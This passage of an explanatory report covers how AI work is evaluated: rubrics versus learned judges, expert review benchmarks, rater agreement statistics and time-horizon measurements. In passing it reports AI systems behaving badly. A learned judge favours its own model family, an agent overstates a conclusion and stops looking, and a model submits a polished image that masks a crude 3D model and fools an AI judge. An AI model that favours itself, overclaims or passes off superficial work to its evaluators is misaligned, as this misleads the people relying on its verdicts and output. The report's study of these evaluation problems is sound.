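The written criteria capture 57 percent of what the full model can predict, not 57 percent of everything readers like. The full model, with an AUC of 0.792, still misorders about one pair in five. Some of these errors come from chance or personal taste, and some may come from shared taste that the model failed to learn.

#### Were the rubrics good enough?

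Comparing a good model with a bad rubric could produce a large gap. Spangher and colleagues tried to avoid this by searching for criteria with four automated methods. In one, they showed a language model the texts that the current criteria got wrong and asked it for new criteria. They also drew on a bank of 53,413 criteria taken from published rubrics, professional guidance and the rules of online communities. For the stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665.

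To estimate what the search had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. Let $G$ be the improvement from the last round of searching and $\mu$ the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the search finds criteria roughly in order of importance, the ones still missing should add at most about

$$G\mu + G\mu^2 + G\mu^3 + \dots = \frac{G\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

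For example, if the last round proposed 100 criteria, of which 20 were new, and raised the AUC by 0.004, further searching should add at most $0.004 \times 0.2/0.8 = 0.001$. By this estimate, even an endless search would reach an AUC of only 0.668 for the stories. The researchers tested the formula by cutting their searches short at 30 points, and the later gains were within the predicted limit every time.

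Better prompts and judges didn't close the gap either. An ideal model judge would raise the AUC by an estimated 0.031 at most on any task. For the stories, that would increase the articulated share from 57 to about 67 percent.

But the method estimates only what more searching of the same kind would find. No expert wrote a rubric for the study. Its criteria also apply to every text in a task, whereas a FrontierCode maintainer writes criteria for one change and HealthBench's physicians write them for one conversation. A rubric for a single case can include things that a general one leaves out. For example, no general rubric for C++ code would mention the later lines of a warning in jsonschema. The gaps in this study therefore don't show how much FrontierCode or HealthBench misses.

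#### Was the full model measuring taste?

A trained model can also predict verdicts from cues unrelated to quality. A post may get more votes because of the time of day it went up. Horror prompts might attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes, so the model could learn to reward the word "I". If the full model relies on such cues, the gap will look bigger than it is.

Spangher and colleagues looked for these cues in several ways, including scrambling the text to see whether the model could still predict the verdict. They deleted some cues, such as signatures and links. For others, they compared only texts that were similar in that respect, such as texts of similar length, or estimated how much of the model's score the cue explained and subtracted it. To test their detection method, they added a footnote mark to 55 percent of the popular jokes and 15 percent of the unpopular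 ones, and the method detected the mark.

For the stories, the full model's AUC fell from 0.79 towards an estimated limit of 0.73 as the researchers corrected for more cues, up to 70. At that limit, the gap between the rubrics and the full model would be about half as large, and the articulated share would be $0.165/0.23$, or about 72 percent. This figure is rough because the same corrections could also lower the rubrics' AUC. Spangher and colleagues estimate that the rubrics miss 34 to 43 percent, so the articulated share of 57 percent corresponds to the top of that range.

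### Results in different fields

The table gives the articulated share for some of the tasks.

| Field | Verdict | Share that written criteria capture |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Range across tasks | 72 to 92% |
| Mathematics | Range across tasks | 74 to 92% |
| Academic papers | Prizes | 64% |
| Academic papers | Acceptance by a conference | 61% |
| Academic papers | Later citations | 58% |
| Fiction | Readers' upvotes | 57% |
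| Fiction | Editors' best-of lists | No measurable gap |
| Humour | Readers' upvotes for jokes | About 85% |

Written criteria captured quite well what makes a joke popular, which surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. One of the best criteria was whether a joke sets up an expectation and then reveals something else. Programs captured only about a third of what the written criteria did, the lowest proportion of any field, so the criteria depend on a reader who already understands jokes.

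In mathematics, programs written to check correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted on a question-and-answer site, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as whether every step follows from the one before, reached about 0.65. The proof assistant Lean would be far more reliable for checking whether a proof is correct, but someone who asks a question also wants an answer they can follow.

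The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement, with a moderate correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Written criteria worked best for selections by experts and worst for votes by large groups. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a social group. The pattern fits that idea, but there are other explanations. A prize committee often has written criteria and may have to justify its decision, while Reddit users don't have to explain their upvotes. The tasks also differ in many ways besides the number of judges.

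Someone choosing between pieces of work needs to know how often each predictor picks the right one. The researchers took groups of competing texts, such as the answers to one question, and counted how often each predictor's top pick was the text people had chosen. The table's last column covers only the groups where the two predictors picked different texts.

| Verdict | Full model's advantage in correct picks | Full model right, compared with rubrics right |
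|---|---|---|
| Citations of a paper | 17.1 points | 4.4 to 1 |
| Acceptance of a paper | 10.9 points | 2.1 to 1 |
| Accepted answers in mathematics | 6.7 points | 1.4 to 1 |
| Upvotes for a story | 6.1 points | 1.5 to 1 |

The full model chose better than the rubrics did in 13 of the 16 tasks where the comparison was possible. The size of the articulability gap was a poor predictor of how much worse the rubrics did. The gap was smaller for accepted answers in mathematics than for votes on answers, but relying on rubrics lost more correct picks. When competing texts are nearly equal in quality, even a small omission from a rubric can change which one is chosen.

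The researchers also used both predictors to rank stories written by language models. For a prompt about a necromancer, the rubrics' top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with perfect marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model's top-ranked story was a first-person account with no dialogue, which got perfect marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff. Across many prompts, the full model's top-ranked stories did fairly well on the rubrics, but the rubrics' top-ranked stories did less well with the full model. Spangher and colleagues see this as a warning about training models against rubrics. However, no readers judged these stories, so the experiment shows only that the two predictors rank them differently.

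### What the gaps can tell an examiner

The study measured preference, while this report is about competence. The two overlap when a maintainer refuses bad code, but a maintainer may also refuse good code because the project has other priorities. Citations partly measure how much attention a paper gets. The difference is clearest in the mathematics result, where a predictor could do quite well at guessing which answer people accepted without being able to tell whether it was right. The articulability gap therefore can't be read as the share of competence that written checks miss.

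The gap also can't be read as the amount of tacit knowledge, because some of what the criteria missed is easy to name. Two people looked for what was common to texts that the full model rated much higher than the rubrics did, and named clear writing, a twist and novelty, among other things. Adding these to the criteria closed very little of the gap. "Novel compared with other papers in this field" is a good written criterion, but a judge can apply it only if it knows the other papers. The full model had read thousands of them during training, while the judge saw one at a time. In cases like this, the difficulty may be the judge's lack of knowledge rather than the limits of what words can express. A criterion that means little to a student may be enough for an expert, and a judge with access to the relevant literature might apply the same rubric better.

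The learned models were also small. The researchers trained all of them from Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters. They trained each full model only once. A larger model might capture more shared preference that the rubrics miss, which would widen the gap, while a more knowledgeable judge would narrow it. It isn't clear which effect would be bigger.

The shares become unstable when the predictors do little better than guessing. For one task about comments on proposed government regulations, the AUC of the written criteria was either 0.612 or 0.524, depending on how the researchers divided the data. Guessing would score 0.5, and the first figure exceeds that by almost five times as much as the second. The results for fiction and peer review are more trustworthy, but a difference of a few percentage points between two fields probably means very little.

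Even with these limits, the study is evidence that tacit standards can be partly put into words, and that adding items to a rubric isn't enough to capture them fully. Written criteria captured more than half of what a trained model predicts about fiction, and 72 percent or more about software. But 144 criteria for a short story did worse than they should have if a rubric only needed more items.

### Learned judges

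The full model is a third way of checking work, alongside programs and rubrics. A company could train a model on its experts' past decisions and use it to accept or reject new work. Such a *learned judge* applies a standard that nobody has written down. The tests seem to lack such a standard when a patch passes them and a maintainer still refuses it.

Checking the learned judge is harder. The obvious method is to compare its decisions with expert decisions it didn't see in training. If it agrees with the experts on 80 percent of a random sample of 200 patches, its true rate of agreement on that kind of patch is probably within about 6 percentage points of 80 percent. A few days of expert time can therefore be enough to check a judge that will grade many thousands of patches. But the estimate holds only if the new patches resemble the sample.

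New work written by AI systems may not resemble old work written by people. When Spangher and colleagues used their full model to rate machine-written mathematics answers, it gave higher ratings to answers from its own model family, so they had to leave those answers out of the comparison. A learned judge with this bias could agree well with experts about human work and still rate one company's AI higher than it deserves.

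The cues that inflated the story results are a problem here too. Anyone reading a rubric that rewarded stories for being posted at a busy time of day would find the rule absurd. In a learned judge, the same rule would be spread across billions of parameters, and an examiner would have to suspect it before testing for it. Metamorphic tests help with the cues that people think of, by checking that the score stays the same when, for example, a footnote mark is added to a joke or the variables in a patch are given equally clear new names.

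A learned judge also explains its verdicts poorly. A contributor whose patch fails the `LOG_WARNING()` criterion can read the criterion and then fix the patch or argue that the maintainer is wrong. If a learned judge gives the patch a score of 0.3, the contributor has no stated reason to dispute. A language model can suggest one, but it may not be what produced the score.

Rubrics and learned judges make different mistakes, so it is useful to run both and have a person review the cases where they disagree. Letting the learned judge settle those cases alone would be risky. When the two chose different papers and one of them had picked the more heavily cited paper, the learned judge was right about four times out of five. For stories, the learned judge picked the readers' favourite three times out of five, and the rubrics picked it the other two.

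## Expert judgement without written criteria

A learned judge copies decisions that experts have already made. An examiner can also show experts new work and have them accept it, reject it or choose between it and another piece, without a list of criteria. Ideally the experts don't know whether a person or an AI system produced the work.

Expert judgement can check work against a standard nobody has stated, because experts can apply a standard without describing it. One project in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work, asks for a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes Claude Fable 5's ring as much better than earlier AI attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone have a lazy rounded design. A client wouldn't normally mention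 prongs in the brief, and the writer of a rubric might not think of them before seeing this ring, but someone who knows jewellery can see the problem by looking at the model.

An expert may need an hour to reach a verdict, and a second expert may disagree, whereas a test suite runs in seconds, gives the same result each time and shows which assertion failed. Experts can write down their reasons, but nobody can check that those reasons produced the verdict.

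### Comparing AI work with a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model did each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task.

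The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. That is slightly below parity, because ties count as successes and two equally good professionals would each score a little over 50 percent. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a win rate of 70.9 percent two months later, apparently for GPT-5.2.

A losing piece of work may still be usable. OpenAI showed other experts a sample of GPT-5's losing entries, and their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In about 29 percent of the ratings, the experts called the work bad or worse, including roughly 3 percent in which they called it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. In another 23 percent, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's version. An employer deciding whether to use a model without supervision might care more about the catastrophic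 failures than about the win rate.

The experts' standard was unstated, but the tasks were mostly well explained. OpenAI left out work that needs extensive tacit knowledge or conversation with other people. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing context.

Expert review is also expensive enough to change whether a model is worth using. Suppose a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. If $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the professional's own working time and $w$ the model's win rate, then

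$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1 - w)H.$$

On average, $R$ was 109 minutes and $H$ was 404. GPT-5 took about 5 minutes and won 39 percent of the time, so the expected time is $5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360$ minutes, which is 11 percent less than working without the model. GPT-4o won 12.5 percent of the time, so the same procedure takes about 464 minutes, an hour longer than working without it.

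### Asking whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

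The researchers first tried a rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy it and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

The evaluators know which version is the freelancer's, so the comparison isn't blind. The team combines trained workers with subject experts, so not all the evaluators are practitioners. They took 11 minutes on average, far less than GDPval's graders. That may be enough to judge a video that lasts eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested, but better work will need a closer look.

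At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety now reports 15.8 percent for Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a top score of 16.1 percent. With 240 projects, chance alone could move Fable 5's score by about 5 points either way. The newer models also had better tools, including a second agent that criticised the work before submission, so not all of the rise comes from the models.

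Both original studies tested GPT-5. Experts preferred its work to a professional's 39 percent of the time on GDPval, but it succeeded on only 1.7 percent of the freelance projects. The two benchmarks cover different work, and the freelance projects are longer and more visual. "As good as a professional" therefore means little unless we specify which professional and which job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in both are fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI can take over a whole occupation.

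Epoch AI has tested AI models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 percent on a rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Because of the rubric, this is only partly judgement without written criteria, but the case is useful because an organisation usually knows what it would accept from its own staff.

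### Research that its own experts rejected

Research is hard to judge because even specialists may need months to understand a question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore chose judges who had already spent that time. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use and rented processors. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

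The agents did all the engineering, except that the researchers had to patch one bug in the agent software. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

One research question was how to detect when the data fed to a certain type of model has changed in character. The agent tried several signals from inside the model on small or artificial datasets, discarded them all within 14 hours and argued in a paper that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had supplied code to reproduce its results, so the paper could have passed a check that the code ran and gave the stated numbers. The agent went wrong in what it concluded from those numbers and in deciding to stop looking.

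The verdicts should be treated with some caution because the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way and were coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. But an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. This supports the verdicts only to a limited extent, because the AI reviewer wasn't given a good paper to see whether it would accept one. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults. Two questions are too few to establish how often agents fail at research, but the reviews are public, so other specialists can dispute the reviewers' reasons.

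### Measuring agreement between raters

A single verdict may reflect the work or the person judging it. Giving the same work to two raters helps to separate these, but the percentage of verdicts on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two raters each accept half of 100 items:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 35 | 15 |
| Rater A rejects | 15 | 35 |

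They agree on 70 items. If they had both tossed coins, they would still have agreed on about 50, since both would accept a quarter of the items and both would reject another quarter. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.4$$

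Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The published studies mostly report raw agreement, but rough values of kappa follow from their figures:

| Decision | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: model's work or professional's | 70.8% | 50%, if verdicts split evenly | 0.42 |
| Remote Labor Index: which of two AI systems did better | 56.9% | 33% | 0.36 |
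| Remote Labor Index: accept or reject | 94.4% | 95%, if each rater accepts 2.5% | About 0 |
| NeurIPS: accept or reject | 75% | 62.5% | 0.33 |

The NeurIPS row comes from experiments in 2014 and 2021, which Kirgis and colleagues summarise. Two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. One committee would have rejected about half of the papers that another accepted. These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly 25 percent of the papers, and the chance agreement in the table is calculated from that rate.

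The most impressive-looking figure, 94.4 percent agreement, is the least informative. When nearly all the work is bad, two raters who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of it would agree about 95 percent of the time. If the individual raters each accepted 5 percent, chance agreement would be 90.5 percent and kappa about 0.4. The raw figure can't distinguish these cases. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, but that wouldn't necessarily mean the judging had got worse.

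Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa suits their data less well because their graders could also declare a tie, but versions of kappa exist for ordered scores. Without a correction for chance agreement, their finding that experts agree most about the weakest models is hard to interpret. Two raters who each prefer GPT-4o's work 12.5 percent of the time would agree on 78 percent of items by chance.

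More raters reduce the noise. If each rater is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time and a majority of five about 94 percent. Averaging over many items also helps and is feasible at scale. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gathered over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks.

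But averaging doesn't remove errors that mostly go one way. If none of an agent's work were acceptable and the raters wrongly passed 2 percent of it, the agent would get credit for about five of 240 projects. The top agent at the launch of the Remote Labor Index was credited with only six. Mazeika and colleagues therefore re-examine every AI deliverable that the raters marked as a success.

Examiners also need to know how accepted human work would score under the same judgement. In METR's study, maintainers approved only 68 percent of human patches that their projects had already merged. The Remote Labor Index has no such baseline, because it counts the freelancer's version as a success by definition. A second competent freelancer might fail to match that version on some projects, so the human score may be below 100 percent.

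### Polish and shared blind spots

Good presentation can sway expert judges. On GDPval, the leading model excelled at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. OpenAI then prompted GPT-5 to inspect its files and fix such errors, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the judges were biased, because the prompt also asked for correctness checks, and black squares throughout a report do make it worse. An examiner could isolate the effect of presentation by showing experts the same content in plain and attractive layouts and measuring how often their verdicts change.

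Style can also reveal the source. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not edit the text, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognises AI work may mark it more harshly or more leniently, probably depending on the expert.

A majority vote can't correct a mistake that all the raters make. Two food inspectors who never take a meat slicer apart will both pass one that is dirty inside. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line, so two committees can easily miss the same faulty line. Cognition's reviewers found that software maintainers also merge code with subtle faults. Shared mistakes like these don't lower kappa, because it measures only how well raters agree. An examiner can look for blind spots by planting known faults in good work and counting how many the experts catch, as mutation testing does for a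 test suite.

### Work beyond the judge's ability

A judge needs to be able to tell good work from work that only looks good, but doesn't need to be able to do the work. Telling the two apart may get harder as AI systems improve.

The Center for AI Safety ran a revealing experiment on this when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI system's. The researchers set its threshold so that it accepted about 3 percent of the work of four earlier models, close to the human figure. They then gave it work from two newer models:

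| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could track relative progress, but its threshold stopped working once the work got better. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D model in software and inspect it to discover this, which AI agents still do badly. Human experts could also miss flaws in work that they lack the skill or time to inspect, and then there would be no better verdict to expose the error.

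One remedy is *assisted review*, in which an AI system looks for faults and a person decides how much they matter. The research experiment gives some grounds for hope. An AI reviewer pointed out that six failed statistics don't establish that no signal would help, before Nguyen objected to that conclusion. However, the AI reviewers mixed such decisive objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. The agents also relied too much on the most lenient of their reviewing tools. An expert might have found the important objections faster with the AI reviewers' list than without it, but the study didn't test that.

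In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts in front of a person. The idea is that someone who couldn't find a flaw may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. For example, a reader who couldn't design a detector can follow the argument that a seventh statistic might succeed where six failed. Debate looks less promising where the verdict depends on a trained eye. If one system says the prongs on a ring look cheap and the other says they look elegant, a judge who knows nothing about jewellery still can't tell which is right.

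Waiting for real outcomes avoids some of these problems. A weak chess player can't tell whether a grandmaster's strange move is brilliant, but can see who wins the game. Measurement can also overturn an expert's verdict. When Qi and colleagues timed merged patches that were meant to speed up software, the results contradicted the experts' verdict on many of them.

Many outcomes take much longer than a timing test, and other causes can affect them. The Remote Labor Index leaves out search-engine optimisation because evaluators would have to wait to see whether a site rises in the rankings, and a competitor's mistake could be the reason it does. The wait is a particular problem with AI systems because they improve quickly. The best score on the index rose sixfold in under a year, so a system may have been replaced by the time a year's results are in.

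## What a test score shows about performance in use

People usually rely on tests to decide whether to adopt an AI system, because results from real use arrive late. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to approve or refuse staff expense claims. It tests the agent on 300 past claims, and the agent decides every one correctly.

To conclude that the agent is competent, the company has to infer from the agent's performance on the 300 claims how it would perform on all claims of the same kind, and from that how it will perform on the claims staff submit next year. If the company also credits the agent with "financial judgement", it has to infer that ability from the score. Any of these inferences can fail, even if the answer key is perfect.

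### How many passes are enough?

If the agent gets a proportion $p$ of claims wrong, the chance that it gets $n$ randomly chosen claims all right is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95 percent confidence, the company needs enough claims that an agent this bad would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

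| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of passes needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. The company's 300 passes are therefore just enough to show that the agent fails on less than 1 percent of claims. If it handles 50,000 claims a year, it could still make nearly 500 wrong decisions. A single failure in the test would have raised the number of claims needed to 473.

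Testing software for very low failure rates takes impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Someone testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure, and someone testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the bugs found in one real program and calculated that finding the last one that mattered would take 340,000 years.

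Butler and Finelli found an exception for software that receives inputs rarely but runs quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the billion-mission target takes only 1.3 years of testing. An expense-claims agent is more like this system than like a flight computer, since the company can run old claims as fast as its computers allow. But Butler and Finelli point out that the tester also has to determine whether each answer is right. If an accountant needs ten minutes per claim, checking 2,995 claims will take about 500 hours.

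### Running the same task again

Many AI systems give different answers when someone runs the same task twice. An examiner with 100 tasks might therefore run each one ten times and collect 1,000 results. The examiner learns much less from these than from results on 1,000 different tasks, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

The *within-task correlation*, written $\rho$, measures this. It is 0 if two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if all the runs of a task have the same result. With $k$ tasks and $m$ runs of each, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

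$$\frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{100 \times 10}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 182$$

if the correlation is 0.5. For a pass rate near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, whereas 1,000 independent runs would give about 3. Even with endless repeats, the 100 tasks would never be worth more than 200 independent runs. The examiner would learn as much about the overall pass rate from 182 different tasks run once each.

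The correlation between runs of the same task can be higher than 0.5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, the correlation was about 0.67. METR now runs each task six times, and at that correlation six runs give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

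Tasks can also resemble each other. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, grouped by similarity into about 80 families. To estimate the uncertainty in a result, its researchers repeatedly draw random samples of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at those tasks, and see how much the result changes.

Repeating a test can still show whether an agent that scores 50 percent always succeeds on the same half of the tasks or succeeds on each task half the time. Users can learn which tasks to give the first kind of agent, and they can rerun the second kind until it succeeds, provided they have some way to recognise success.

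### Errors over a long job

A test of single steps can give a misleading impression of a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, the chance of completing 20 steps is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent, and any error fails the job, it will complete a 100-step job about 37 percent of the time. To complete a 20-step job 99 percent of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.95 percent of the time.

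Multiplying the results for each part of a job to predict the result for the whole assumes that mistakes are independent. If mistakes are mostly concentrated in a few difficult jobs, more of the other jobs will succeed. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts, while one that builds on an early mistake may do worse. Testing whole jobs is therefore usually safer.

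### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR's best-known measurements use whole jobs, mostly software tasks. METR measures the length of each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the equivalent for an 80% success rate.

The estimates come from fitting a curve to the model's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon for a success rate $p$ is

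$$h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the task length by a factor of at least five.

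Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the two figures imply that $\beta$ is about 0.84, which puts the 95% horizon at about 29 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes. These extrapolations are too uncertain to rely on. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But the calculation does show that an employer can learn little from a 50% horizon about what work is safe to leave unchecked.

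When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50 percent success doesn't address reliability at all. That is a fair criticism of how people use the graph, but 50 percent is a sensible level for measuring progress because an examiner can estimate it from far fewer tasks than a higher one would require. It can also be good enough for a user who has a reliable way to check the output, such as Lean for proofs.

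Even the 50% horizon is very uncertain for the strongest models, because they solve most of the longest tasks and leave few failures from which to estimate their limit. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Timothy Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

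The time horizon also depends on the shape of the curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, so the model looked more reliable by that measure.

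### When the cases in use are different

All these calculations treat the test cases as a random sample of the cases that will come up in use. The company's 300 claims may be a fair sample of last year's claims, but next year the staff may travel to different countries, or learn which claims the agent lets through.

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. Suppose another agent gets 95 percent of claims for domestic trips right and 40 percent of claims for foreign trips. If 80 percent of the test claims are domestic, its score is

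$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 84\%.$$

If the company then expands abroad and 80 percent of its claims are foreign, the agent will get 51 percent right, although it hasn't changed. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) use the term *ecological validity* for how closely a test resembles the conditions of use. They note that a test can therefore be valid for one user and not for another. The company could have predicted the drop by recording the agent's accuracy on each kind of claim and recalculating the average for the new mix. That wouldn't work for a kind of claim the test didn't include.

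Systems that looked identical in testing can also behave differently under new conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies why. Training finds a network that fits the examples, but many networks fit them about equally well, just as addition and Kripke's function both fit any list of sums of small numbers. The examples therefore *underspecify* the network, and the one that training produces can depend on accidents, such as the random numbers it starts from.

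D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kinds of network several times, changing only details like these. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed when conditions changed, for example when tested on eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A hospital with that camera could not have used the ordinary scores to choose between the networks.

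Current language models differ in much more than their starting numbers, so equal scores are even weaker evidence that two of them will behave alike. Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, for example, scored similarly on the older version of FrontierCode but much further apart on the newer one.

#### From benchmark tasks to work inside AI companies

METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with the existing code. It therefore suggests treating a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

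Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes further differences from METR's own list. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks are and how much judgement they need. The AI system doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents, rarely has to use a limited resource carefully, and rarely faces a situation where a single mistake has very serious consequences. A system could lack all the skills these situations require and still lose few points.

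In 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well AI does on tasks inside their own companies. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these with what METR's chart would suggest for recent models:

| Company | Task length at 80% success inside the company | How many times longer the chart's trend implies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 9 minutes | 41 |
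| OpenAI | About 16 minutes, as adjusted by Naam | 33 |

Naam's adjustment favours the AI systems, since it allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools. Even so, his comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR hadn't measured these models, so he estimated their horizons from a general index of AI capability. The human times may not be comparable either, because an expert in a particular field might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. But even if that difference accounts for a factor of ten, the chart's figures are still three or four times too long.

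Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do in the real world. The figures support him if readers use a time horizon to predict how well AI will do in their own office, which METR tells them not to do. But the figures don't show that the horizons are wrong for the kind of task METR uses.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports the new results and describes capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who had seen only the models'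 coding results would have had little reason to expect either failure.

### What the score is a score of

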